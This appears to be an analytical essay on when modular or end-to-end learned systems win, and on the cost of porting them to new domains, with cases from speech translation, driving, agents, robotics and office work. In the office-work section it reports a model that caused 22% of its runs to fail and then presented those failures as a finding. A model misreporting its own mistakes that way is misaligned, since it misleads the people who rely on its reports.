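Translating speech is a good test of Ng's rule. Transcribed speech and translated text are both plentiful, but recordings paired with translations are scarce. A cascade, which transcribes the speech and then translates the transcript, can learn from both plentiful kinds of data. A direct model is limited to the scarce paired recordings unless its developers find a way to compensate for the shortage.

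The International Conference on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT) compares such systems every year. Its *Offline ST track* (2026) counts a system as end-to-end only if it produces no intermediate text, such as a transcript, and every part used in translation was trained on the whole task.

Early direct models seemed about to overtake cascades, but language models gave cascades a much better translator. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) reports that cascades again did better than direct systems across several language pairs in the 2024 and 2025 evaluations. A cascade can also need little new data. *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2025 Simultaneous Speech Translation Translation task* (2025) describes how a team adapted pretrained components to translate long talks as they happened, without extensive translated data from the field or specialised end-to-end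 training.

Cascades were still common in 2026. For translation, the Karlsruhe system described in *Multilingual Long-Form Speech Instruction Following* (2026) first transcribed English speech and then passed the text to a translation model with 12 billion parameters. *Streaming Translation and Transcription Through Speech-to-Text Causal Alignment* (2026) cites two more cascades, NeMo and Pinch-AST, among that year's entries for simultaneous translation. These examples show that engineers chose to build cascades, but a comparison of results would be stronger evidence that cascades still compete.

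Papi and colleagues tested 22 systems on 16 collections of speech, covering 13 language pairs and conditions such as background noise, strong accents and stuttering. Twelve systems were cascades, four were direct models built for speech, and six were speech language models, which developers make by extending a text language model to take in sound directly. The table gives the best score of each kind for translation out of English, on an automatic measure of quality where 100 is perfect.

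| Collection | Best cascade | Best speech language model | Best direct speech model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLEURS (sentences read aloud) | 93.6 | 94.7 | 88.6 |
| CoVoST2 (sentences read by volunteers) | 88.9 | 87.7 | 87.4 |
| Europarl-ST (parliamentary debates) | 92.5 | 91.8 | 77.1 |
| WMT (YouTube videos) | 66.2 | 66.3 | 26.6 |

Cascades and speech language models score about the same. The gap must be about two points for human judges to agree with the ranking 90% of the time, and none of the gaps between these two columns is that large. The direct speech models score far lower on two of the four collections. Papi and colleagues concluded that cascades were the most reliable overall, because only two of the six speech language models, Voxtral and Qwen3-Omni, regularly kept up with them.

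In a small test, human judges also rated the cascade highest. Native speakers scored 60 translations for each of eight language pairs, giving the cascade an average of 81.7, the speech language model 80.4 and the direct speech model 78.3. The cascade came first in five of the eight pairs. The speech language model made ten omissions and the cascade six, but these numbers are too small to be strong evidence of a difference.

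Some of the results match the usual account of the disadvantages of modules. Under background noise, recognisers often produced words that nobody had said. The language model received only the transcript, so it repeated or even amplified these errors. Most speech language models handled noise at least as well as the cascades.

Cascades were more robust to emotional speech than all the speech language models except Qwen3-Omni, even though direct models were expected to have an advantage because a transcript discards tone of voice. However, the measure scores the translated text and may not reflect a loss of tone. Cascades also handled whole talks well, while two of the speech language models scored more than 90% lower on long passages than on short ones.

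These comparisons don't separate the effect of the design from the quality of the parts. Papi and colleagues therefore also compared Qwen3-Omni with four cascades that used a language model from the same family, Qwen3. Qwen3-Omni beat the best of the four in five of seven tests, by between 0.1 and 1.4 points, and lost the other two by 0.6 and 0.5. With similar language models, integration gives a small advantage, but it takes additional training, while the cascades combine existing models.

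Speech language models have largely avoided the shortage of translated recordings because they too begin as modules. Developers typically connect a speech encoder trained on recordings to a language model trained on text, then train the two together. This keeps most of the data savings of a cascade without the intermediate transcript. The choice between cascades and end-to-end systems has therefore partly become a choice about when to join the modules.

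The results don't show how the systems perform when data is scarce, because the languages tested (English, German, French, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Dutch and Chinese) all have plenty of recordings and text. Papi and colleagues cite other research in which direct systems still struggled with languages with little data. The models in their own study all had fewer than 32 billion parameters, and larger or newer ones may do better.

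### Self-driving cars

Driving has moved further towards end-to-end learning than many people expected. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua trace the idea of end-to-end driving to ALVINN, a vehicle with a neural network that Dean Pomerleau described in 1989. In 2018 Ng was still sceptical of the approach and preferred a system with separate modules for detecting cars, detecting pedestrians and planning a path.

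His rule helps explain the change. A car with cameras records what the driver saw and did, so ordinary driving produces labelled input-output pairs as a by-product. Tesla sells many cars with cameras and can collect these pairs on a scale no research project could match. Even at that scale, near-collisions and other rare events remain scarce.

In early 2024 Tesla released version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. The company says this version replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code with one network for driving in cities. The network takes in camera images and produces driving commands. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the work, defended the design in October 2025 with the example of a large puddle. The car can drive through it or briefly enter the oncoming lane, and it is hard to write a rule that weighs the two correctly. The network can still output a three-dimensional map of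 the space around the car, which engineers use for checking.

The British company Wayve also trains a single network to drive, and licenses it to carmakers, who choose the sensors. Nissan's prototype added radar and a laser scanner (lidar) to the cameras. End-to-end learning therefore doesn't require a camera-only car, although public arguments about Tesla often conflate the two.

Waymo, which runs robotaxis, combines modular and end-to-end design. In December 2025 it described a large model with three main parts. One fuses data from cameras, radar and lidar for quick reactions. Another, based on Google's Gemini language model, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. The third uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path. Waymo can train the parts jointly, because the training signal passes through all of them, but they also exchange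 descriptions of recognisable objects such as vehicles and lanes. Separate software checks the proposed path before the car follows it.

Mobileye has stayed closest to the modular design. It develops one perception system that uses only cameras and another that uses radar and lidar, so that each can cover for the other, as in the 2016 paper. It also limits what the planning software may do with explicit rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and a colleague published in 2017. The rule for following another car sets a minimum distance:

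d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the car behind, u is the speed of the car in front, and ρ is the reaction time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at a during the reaction time and then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at B at most. If both cars are travelling at 30 metres a second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the distance is about 79 metres. A regulator can check or change such a rule without retraining anything, but the rule only works if the perception modules detect the car in front.

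By the end of 2025, none of the four relied on hand-written rules for most of the driving. They differed mainly in how much structure and checking they kept around the learned parts, and all of them still needed large amounts of data.

Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that across 56.7 million miles without a human driver, its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than their benchmark for human drivers. This is good evidence about Waymo's whole service on the roads where it operated, but weak evidence about which architecture is best, because Waymo also has more sensors than Tesla, detailed maps, remote staff who can advise the car, and control over where and when it drives.

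Miles driven with a person at the wheel are even harder to interpret, because the driver may take over before a crash. The record then measures the software and the driver together, and the software could look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on how attentive the driver was.

Deaths are so rare that even the whole-system comparison takes a long time. Americans suffer about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a system does better, a company with no deaths at all would need

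3 ÷ (1.2 per 100 million miles) = 250 million miles

where 3 is roughly −ln(0.05). This is the 1/ε of Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, and it applies to a modular car as well unless one accepts their assumption that the modules fail almost independently. Strictly speaking, the count starts again after every major software update. To isolate the effect of architecture, somebody would have to run two designs in the same cars, with the same sensors, on the same roads. That would resemble the comparison of Qwen3-Omni with the Qwen3 cascades, but the companies have no commercial reason to do it.

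### Language models with tools and checkers

A language-model agent has a core trained end to end, with modules around it. The surrounding software, which engineers call a scaffold, supplies tools, memory, instructions and checks. These modules differ from the stages of an old speech recogniser because the model's output usually determines when they are used.

Several of them save data in the way the parcel example describes. A model with a calculator only has to learn when to multiply, so it does not need examples of every kind of multiplication. Retrieval, which finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input, does something similar for facts. When an insurer's policy terms change, it can add the new terms to the document store that day instead of writing training examples about them.

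Checkers deal with the accumulation of errors. Suppose an agent has to complete 20 steps and gets each right 95% of the time. It finishes the whole task without a mistake in 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of attempts. Now add a checker that catches 80% of the mistakes, raises no false alarms and lets the agent try a failed step once more. The chance that a step ends up wrong is

0.05 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 1.2%

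and the agent now completes 0.988²⁰ ≈ 79% of the tasks. The model itself has not improved at all.

The gain depends on the checker being good. The Karlsruhe team's 2026 experiments give an idea of how difficult that can be outside fields where a program can verify the answer. The team compared ways of choosing the best of several candidate outputs in transcription, question answering and summarising. A perfect selector, which knew the right answers, improved the results by 17.5 on the team's average measure. The best practical selector achieved 4.7. Of the ten practical methods, seven made the results worse on average than simply taking the model's first choice. Most of the useful gains came in transcription. (In mathematics, proof checkers are reliable enough to supply a training signal as well.)

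A scaffold can greatly affect how well a model performs. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted ARC Prize, which runs the test, as saying that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Because the model was the same, its training data cannot account for the gap of almost 30 points.

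The adapted setup may have scored higher because it supplied something the model lacked, such as a well-organised record of earlier moves, that training would otherwise have had to provide. Or the standard setup may have got in the way of an ability the model already had, as a transcript does when it discards tone of voice. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Either way, the 70.3% understates what the model can do with suitable software, and the 100% reflects both the model and the scaffold.

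The argument from labour also depends on what the engineers adapted the scaffold to. They fitted it to a family of models, and if it contains nothing specific to the games, other tasks can reuse it. Such a scaffold belongs to F, the one-off part of the cost formula, while a scaffold full of instructions for handling one insurer's claims belongs to v.

### Modules that more data would replace

One test of whether a module compensates for missing data is whether engineers would still want it if examples of the whole task were free. The table applies this test to modules from the three cases and from speech recognition.

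| Module | What it is for | Still wanted with unlimited data? |
|---|---|---|
| Phonemes and pronunciation lexicon | Knowledge that a small set of recordings does not provide | Rarely |
| Separate speech recogniser in a translator | Use of transcribed speech where translated speech is scarce | Only if somebody also needs the transcript, or the parts are cheaper to maintain |
| Retrieval of company documents | Facts that change or that only some users may see | Yes |
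| Calculator | Exact answers at low cost | Yes |
| Safe-distance rule in a car | A limit that people can inspect and change | Yes |
| Second perception system | Protection when the first one fails | Yes, since even a well-trained system can fail |
| Approval before an agent makes a payment | Control over what the agent may do | Yes |

The modules in the first two rows fit the premise that modular systems compete where data is scarce. They are also the most likely to disappear as data accumulates or as pretrained models supply the missing knowledge. Phonemes have mostly disappeared from speech recognition, and the intermediate transcript may also disappear from speech translation.

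The others serve purposes that more data would not change. A bank would want to approve an agent's large payments however well the agent had learned its job, just as it does with experienced staff. Engineers often keep a calculator because a few lines of code can multiply numbers correctly with very little computation.

Modules kept for control still require labour, and some of that work must be repeated in every domain. A hospital needs different access rules from a bank, and someone who knows the hospital has to write and test them. Better training will not remove that work, because the rules record what the hospital permits rather than what the model can do.

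## What carries over to a new domain and what must be made again

The third premise of the argument from labour is that much of the data and engineering behind a learned system is specific to one domain. One way to test this is to take methods that work in one domain and count what people have to make again before the methods work in another. This total is the porting cost, v in the cost formula.

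*大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026) describes how Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and the data company Snorkel AI built a model that finds patients with HER2-positive cancer in medical records. Specialists wrote eight rules for classifying records, and experts labelled 3,200 real records by hand so that the team could check and refine the labelling. The finished model identified HER2 status with 93% accuracy, and staff now use it to screen patients for clinical trials.

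| Part of the porting cost | What it covers | In a project of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Examples for the model to learn from | Records that a program labels by applying the experts' rules |
| Environment and grader | A place to practise and a way to score attempts | Unnecessary if the model learns from labelled records |
| Adaptation | Training on the new data, choosing settings, writing instructions | Revising the rules and retraining |
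| Testing | Finding out how often the system fails, and how | 3,200 records labelled by hand |
| Integration | Connecting the system to other software and to people's work | Access to patient files, and a way to pass names to the trial staff |
| Upkeep | Keeping the system working as its surroundings change | New rules when treatment guidelines change |

A pretrained model mainly reduces the number of labelled records and the amount of further training needed, because its original training data included a good deal of text about cancer. That data did not include this hospital's files or its access rules.

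Nor does pretraining reduce the number of test cases. To estimate an error rate ε to within a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence, a team needs about

n = 96 × (1 − ε) / ε

randomly chosen cases with known answers. For an error rate of 7% that is about 1,300 records, and for 0.7% it is about 13,600. A model that makes a tenth of the errors therefore takes about ten times as many records to test to the same relative precision, and somebody who knows the right answers has to label them. In the hospital project, eight rules did much of the work of labelling the training data, but the team still needed thousands of hand-labelled records to know whether the rules were right.

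### How much data pretraining replaces

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, found a way to express the value of pretraining as an amount of data. They trained some models on Python code from scratch. They pretrained others on ordinary text and then fine-tuned them on Python, which means that they continued the training on a smaller, specialised dataset. Then they worked out how much additional Python a from-scratch model of the same size would have needed to predict Python equally well. They called this amount the effective data transferred. Where Python was scarce, it followed a power law:

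D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

D_T is the effective data transferred and D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, both in characters. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model. The exponents α and β say how quickly the benefit grows with fine-tuning data and with model size, and k is a constant for the pair of fields. For the move from text to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula gives these values:

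| Python available for fine-tuning | Python that pretraining is worth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million characters | 600 million | 600 |
| 10 million | 910 million | 91 |
| 100 million | 1.4 billion | 14 |

Pretraining helps most where the new domain has the least data of its own. "Scaling Laws for Transfer" gives an approximate formula for how much data pretraining saves. In one example, a pretrained model with 40 million parameters was fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python. The paper found that the same model trained from scratch needs about 1,000 times as much Python to perform as well, while the formula gives about 470 times.

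When data is scarce, nearly all the effective data comes from pretraining. Because the exponent α is small, doubling the effective data takes 2^(1/0.18), or about 47, times as much Python. Making the model 2^(1/0.38), or about six, times as large has the same effect. A developer with a small dataset may therefore gain more from a larger pretrained model than from doubling or tripling the dataset.

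The benefit also depends on how closely the pretraining data resembles the new domain. Hernandez and colleagues pretrained another set of models on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages. With no Python for fine-tuning, pretraining on this mix was worth about ten times as much Python data as pretraining on text alone. They considered the gain modest and concluded that training on Python itself was much better than training on similar languages. Pretraining worsened the results of small models that had plenty of Python data, perhaps because it gave them a poor starting point from which they could not fully recover.

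These results date from 2021 and cover only one target, Python, and one skill, predicting the next piece of text. Hernandez and colleagues said it was unclear whether the law would hold for other pairs of fields or for reinforcement learning. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) varied the length of pretraining instead of the size of the model. Its formula includes a "transfer gap", the part of the error that only data from the new domain can reduce, however long the pretraining. The gap differed greatly from one dataset to another, so the Python coefficients are a poor guide to what law or nursing would need.

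### Whether the model has met the subject before

A broadly pretrained model may do well in a new field because it can generalise, or because its pretraining data already contained plenty of examples from the field. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues investigated which explanation holds for models that work with images in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024). "Zero-shot" means performing a task without any examples made for it.

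They took 4,029 concepts, such as kinds of fish and everyday activities, from 27 sets of test tasks. For each concept, they searched the captions in the pretraining data for the word, had an image-tagging program look for the thing itself, and counted the pictures in which both matched. They then compared the counts with the performance of 34 models, of which ten matched pictures with text and 24 generated pictures. Performance rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

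performance ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of pictures)

Each tenfold increase in the number of pictures of a concept raises accuracy by the same number of points. If going from 100 to 1,000 pictures of a bird raises accuracy by eight points, the next eight points take another 9,000 pictures and the eight after that take another 90,000. Most concepts in the datasets were rare, and when the researchers assembled a test of rare concepts, the models all did badly on it.

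The training data might contain more near-copies of the test pictures for common concepts, which could explain the pattern. To check, the researchers took a collection of 200 million pictures and removed the 50 million most similar to the test pictures. The pattern remained, and it also appeared in models trained on entirely artificial pictures.

This is good evidence for the third premise for models of that generation. Their apparent generality came largely from the breadth of the web, and they were weak on subjects the web barely covered. It is weaker evidence for the models of 2026, because a current chatbot can read a description of an unfamiliar bird and reason from it, which models that only match pictures with captions cannot do.

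A small test from October 2026 used models closer to current systems. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report how models played Slay the Spire, a strategy game that is almost ten years old and has been discussed at length online, and its 2026 sequel. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games at the original's basic difficulty. At the hardest setting, it won 17% in the original and 35% in the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier (top players win an estimated 95% of games there and 85% in the original), so the higher figure does not mean that the model played the sequel better. But a model that relied on having read about the original would have done badly in the sequel. The two games are also closely related, much as Python is to other programming languages, so the result is little evidence of how models would perform in a field with no such relative.

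### Rare languages

Speech recognition allows a more direct test because each language is a fairly clear domain with a known amount of data. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced Whisper, which OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet. Of these, 117,000 hours covered 96 languages other than English. Nobody transcribed the audio for OpenAI, but its staff wrote filters to remove bad transcripts and inspected the worst sources by hand.

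When the researchers compared languages, the number of wrong words halved for every 16-fold increase in transcribed audio. Going from 40% wrong words to 10% means halving twice, which takes

16 × 16 = 256 times as much audio

so a language with 40 hours would need more than 10,000. The amount of audio explained most of the differences between languages (the squared correlation, on logarithmic scales, was 0.83). Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean did worse than the trend predicts. Radford and colleagues suggested that these languages gain less from the mostly Indo-European training data, that the model's way of splitting text suits their scripts badly, or that the recordings were poorer.

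The 16-fold figure comes from comparing languages, not from adding audio to one language. A language with few recordings online may differ from English in other ways that make it harder for the model. The figure is still close to the factor of ten that Hestness and colleagues measured for speech by varying the amount of data.

Within English, much more carried over. Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with an earlier model fine-tuned on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. Both got 2.7% of words wrong on clean audiobooks. On 13 other English test sets, including telephone calls and meetings, the earlier model averaged 29.3% and Whisper 12.8%, although Whisper had not been trained on any of those collections. A developer who wanted to transcribe meetings could start straight away with Whisper, though with more mistakes than on audiobooks, but would have needed recordings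 of meetings to use the earlier model.

Three years later, Meta greatly reduced the data needed for a new language. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no speech recogniser had supported before. Meta first pretrained a network on 4.3 million hours of untranscribed speech, then trained it to transcribe. The next table shows how many languages reached a character error rate below 10%.

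| Transcribed speech for training | Languages | Share below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 hours | 249 | 95% |
| 10 to 50 hours | 881 | 95% |
| Less than 10 hours | 546 | 36% |

Ten hours is about a thousandth of the Mandarin that Baidu used for Deep Speech 2. Judged by a standard of 10% character error rate, more than 50 hours brought no further gain. But that standard is loose, since a 10% character error rate can still leave errors in a large share of the words. Much of the material for smaller languages is also religious readings. In one experiment, a version of the system got 2.9% of characters wrong on a test set built from such readings and 20.3% on spontaneous speech that Meta had commissioned. The two sets cover different languages, so the type of speech may not explain the whole difference, but a single language evidently contains several domains.

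For languages with no training data, Keren and colleagues made a version of the system that takes a few transcribed recordings along with the speech it has to transcribe. On 32 languages held out of its transcription training, it got 14.4% of characters wrong with ten examples, while the best version without examples got 26.3% wrong. Given the German phrase "was kommt als nächstes" ("what comes next") as speech, the model without examples wrote "vas comt als nekstes", while the one with examples spelled "was" and "nächstes" correctly.

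Someone who speaks an unsupported language can supply ten examples in an afternoon. The resulting transcripts would be accurate enough for searching an archive of recordings but not for subtitles, because with 14.4% of characters wrong, more than half of all five-letter words would contain a mistake if the errors fell at random. The test was also somewhat favourable, since the examples came from the same collection as the speech to be transcribed, and the network's pretraining audio probably included some of the 32 languages, among them German.

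In Meta's own data collection, the remaining labour consists of recording and transcribing speech. Meta planned to record ten people per language, for an hour each, in 350 to 400 languages, answering questions such as whether it is better to have a few close friends or many acquaintances. At the pace of Baidu's transcribers (27 seconds for a five-second clip), ten hours of speech would take 54 hours to transcribe. Adding the ten hours of recording gives 64 hours of work per language, or about 19,000 hours for 300 languages, which is less than the time needed to transcribe Baidu's unscripted English alone.

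That estimate leaves out most of the difficulty of collecting speech. Pretraining has made ten hours enough for many purposes, but it has not made them easier to collect. For some languages, Meta's contractors could not find ten speakers in time. Some speakers were not comfortable writing their language, and some lived where devices did not support its script, so typists worked from the recordings or from handwritten notes. Spelling varied because many of the languages have no standard. A second contractor checked samples from 206 languages and found that 20 had been filed under the wrong language.

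### New cities for self-driving cars

Extending a system to a new city is a smaller step than extending one to a new language, since roads, vehicles and pedestrians are much the same everywhere. Waymo still prepares for each city separately. Its staff first drive the streets to build a detailed map. The cars then drive themselves, at first with a specialist at the wheel, later with no specialist and only employees as passengers, and finally with the public as passengers.

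Waymo has become faster at launching in new cities. In San Francisco, it took nearly three years just to go from giving rides to selected members of the public, with a specialist in the car, in August 2021 to opening to everyone in June 2024. In Miami, the whole process, including preparation, took about a year. Waymo began preparing in early 2025, removed the specialists in November and started admitting the public in January 2026.

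Only part of the difference is a fall in porting cost. Waymo was still developing the driving system itself while it tested in San Francisco, so much of that work belongs to F, the one-off part of the formula. Waymo also had to wait until August 2023 for California's regulators to let it charge for driverless rides throughout the city at all hours, while Florida requires far fewer permits.

Wayve's driving system does not use detailed maps. The company reported in 2025 that the system, developed on British roads, drove as well in the United States as in Britain after training on 500 hours of American driving collected over eight weeks. One car with two drivers could collect that much by driving about nine hours a day.

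A person was supervising Wayve's cars, however. At 30 miles an hour, the 500 hours used to adapt the system to a new country come to 15,000 miles, far fewer than the 250 million needed to show that driverless cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers do. No company repeats the full test in every city. Waymo can count its record elsewhere as evidence about Miami if the roads are similar enough, so it only needs to test what differs, such as tropical downpours. If the company is wrong about what differs, the local tests may miss the problem.

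### Robots

Robots that handle objects lack the by-product data that helped with speech and driving. In *Science Robotics* in August 2025, the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg described a "100,000-year data gap" between robots and language models, based on how long a person would need to read a language model's training text. The figure is easy to reproduce. Meta trained its Llama 3 models of 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, and at 240 words a minute without a break,

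12 trillion ÷ 240 ≈ 50 billion minutes ≈ 95,000 years

Robot datasets are growing but remain far below this. The startup Generalist reported in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours (about 31 years) of recorded manipulation and was adding 10,000 hours a week. If it kept up that pace, it would have had more than 800,000 hours by December 2026, which is over 90 years, or roughly a thousandth of the gap.

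The comparison probably overstates what robots need. Reading time is an odd unit for robot data, because an hour of video and joint movements contains far more raw information than an hour of reading, although much of it is repetitive. Developers also now commonly build robot models on models pretrained on images and text, which can already recognise a mug and identify the handle as the part people hold. The robot data then has to supply only the movements, though these are missing from the web.

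Many robots can also collect data at once. At an assumed $20 an hour for operators, a hundred thousand years of data (876 million hours) would cost about $17.5 billion in wages. That is less than Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. It would be extravagant for a single use such as folding laundry, but a company might consider it for a general-purpose robot if it were confident that the data would work. Nobody can be confident of that yet, because a new gripper or arm may make part of the old data useless.

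Some companies collect data without using robots. 姚 reports that Mecka AI pays ordinary people to wear motion sensors and film themselves making coffee or repairing appliances, then sells the recordings to makers of humanoid robots. In 2026 investors valued the two-year-old company at $500 million. Recording a human hand is cheaper than recording a robot's, but somebody has to translate the movements to a machine with different joints. Video also doesn't capture how hard the person was gripping, and as Brooks described, there is no tradition of recording touch.

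Goldberg proposed using conventional engineering, with separate modules for seeing, planning and gripping, to build robots good enough to sell, and letting them collect data as they work. Waymo's cars and the parcel-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, already do this. Under this plan, sales of the robots pay for collecting the data, and models trained on that data may later replace the modules. Most of the expense falls on the first useful product in each line of work.

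### Office work

Office work is at the other extreme, since language models are pretrained on a great deal of text about almost every profession. If pretraining carried everything over, a leading model should need no more preparation for a new job than a new employee gets.

Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could do its own work. According to its *How close is AI to taking my job*, in the first trial, early in 2026, a researcher chose three of the organisation's past tasks and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get agents to do it. The agents failed at all three. In a larger test in October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data centre research and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new hire would receive, and one attempt without help.

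Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over. The models did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work requiring judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

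Newer models did not change this conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others in November, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

The test measures what a model can do before anyone has adapted it to the domain. The failures therefore show that adapting the models to this work would take some effort, but not how much. A hundred practice tasks in chart design might fix the clutter, or it might take ten thousand. The models also had to meet the standard at the first attempt, while a new employee would normally get comments on a draft. But Epoch dropped one chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first try, and has partly automated that step in its daily work. This didn't require anyone outside Epoch to build a training set of Epoch's charts.

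Larger projects gave similar results earlier in the year. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes a test built from weeks-long projects, each with many linked tasks and thousands of files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the leading model at the time, Claude Fable 5, fully solved only 3% of the tasks, a figure now out of date because Fable 5 has since had two successors. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable work. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but overlooked details that only emerged from reading several documents together. A missing file is easy to notice, but a reviewer has to know the project well to catch an overlooked detail, so testing becomes more expensive as the failures become subtler.

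A new employee improves with practice, and a model that did the same would need less preparation by its developers. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* summarises an experiment from July 2026 in which leading models played the board game Earthborne Rangers 30 times without improving and scored far below expert players. The models released in the autumn may learn better during use. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 suggests they do, but working out the rules within a game is easier than carrying lessons from one long session to the next, as a job requires.

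Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, judges the model more favourably than Epoch does. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he considers it close to matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, with important gaps in many of those tasks. The two views are compatible because Mollick excludes most actual jobs from the definition, since using a computer is only one of the tasks they contain, and because a model can be excellent at most parts of a piece of work and still fail a standard that requires all of them.

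The strongest evidence against the third premise in office work comes from a much broader survey by Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) at MIT. Workers judged AI output on more than 3,000 text-based tasks from their own occupations, in over 17,000 evaluations. If capability spread one domain at a time, performance should surge in a few occupations while the others did not improve. The researchers found little sign of such surges. Performance was already high and improving quickly across a wide range of tasks.

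We would expect that pattern if general improvements caused most of the gains. But laboratories were also buying practice tasks in dozens of professions at once, which could also have raised performance in many separate domains together. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing professions for which laboratories had bought tasks with similar ones for which they had not, and laboratories keep those purchases secret. The smallest occupations, such as piano tuning, would be a reasonable substitute for the second group, because anyone is unlikely to have commissioned tasks for them.

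### Which costs have fallen

The amount of new training data needed has fallen more than any other requirement. A usable speech recogniser for a new language took thousands of hours of transcribed recordings in 2015 and about ten hours in 2025, and a rough one takes ten examples. Wayve's 500 hours and the hospital's eight rules are other examples of this fall. The fall is smaller where even rare errors matter, because each halving of the error still takes many times more data. It is smallest in robotics, which had no large stock of recorded movement to start from.

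Adapting a model also takes less labour than it used to. Users can add a language to Meta's speech recogniser by supplying recordings, whereas a specialist once had to retrain the network, and an office can adapt a model with written instructions. The saving is less clear for skills a model has to practise. Reinforcement learning requires a model to succeed at some tasks from the start, and pretraining makes that possible, but people still have to build most environments and graders for each kind of work, at the prices laboratories pay for expert-made tasks.

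Testing has not become cheaper in the same way, and better models need larger tests. Integration has changed little in the cases examined here. A hospital still has to grant access to its files, and a robotaxi company needs depots, charging points and an agreement with the local fire service, however well the car drives. Upkeep no longer requires the customer to maintain the model, but the customer has to check it again whenever the supplier replaces it.

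The third premise was largely right about labelled data in 2015, but it now applies mainly to other kinds of work. In fields that the web covers well, a new domain needs far fewer examples than it used to, and most of the remaining work depends on a particular place's records, its rules and what people there consider a good result. In robotics, the premise still holds in its original form.

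## When extending a system to a new domain pays for itself

A company has reason to extend a learned system to a new domain if the system will save more there than it costs to prepare and run. If n sites use the system for T years, the condition is

n(s − r)T > F

where F is the fixed porting cost, which somebody pays once for the domain, s is the yearly saving at each site and r is the yearly running cost at each site. This F belongs to a single domain, so it is part of what the earlier cost formula called v. The rule leaves out discounting, which means that it values a dollar saved in the fifth year as highly as a dollar spent today.

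Suppose it costs $2 million to make a system that reads one kind of insurance form. Each office that uses it saves $50,000 a year and pays $10,000 a year to run it, for five years. An office then contributes

($50,000 − $10,000) × 5 = $200,000

so ten offices break even. (Discounting at 5% a year would raise that to 11.) If F falls tenfold, to $200,000, a single office is enough. The table shows how the answer also depends on the running cost.

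| Yearly running cost per site | Sites needed if F is $2 million | Sites needed if F is $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10 | 1 |
| $40,000 | 40 | 4 |
| $50,000 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

Cheaper porting makes small domains worthwhile, but only where the system saves more than it costs to run. Delay also raises the break-even number. If the offices spend the first 18 months of the five years on contracts and installation, T falls to 3.5 and the number rises from 10 to 15.

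Using a language model can cut set-up work tenfold. *Automatic End-to-End Data Integration using Large Language Models* (2026) compares manual and automatic set-up of software that merges records from several databases. People normally have to match up columns and label examples. This took them at least 19 hours for each use case, while a language model took about 1.9 hours and cost $9 in fees, with comparable results.

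### What it costs to automate a visual task

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of rule in the most detail. Svanberg and colleagues asked which tasks a firm would save money by automating, whereas earlier researchers had mostly asked which tasks AI might be able to do. The study covers only computer vision, where costs were better understood. The team searched an official American database of nearly 20,000 work tasks and picked out 414 that businesses might hand to a vision system, such as checking products for defects or interpreting scans.

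For each task they estimated the cost of a system as accurate as an acceptable worker. The costs fell into three groups:

- **Engineering.** They assumed $1,765,000 to build and install any system and $242,840 a year to maintain it, figures from a case study of a forecasting project.
- **Data and training.** These depend on the accuracy required, so the researchers surveyed people who knew each job, with about nine answers per task. Higher accuracy is very expensive. In their formula, halving the error rate takes roughly 300 times as much data.
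- **Running.** At 40 cents for an hour of useful computing, replacing a full-time worker's 2,000 hours costs at most $800 a year.

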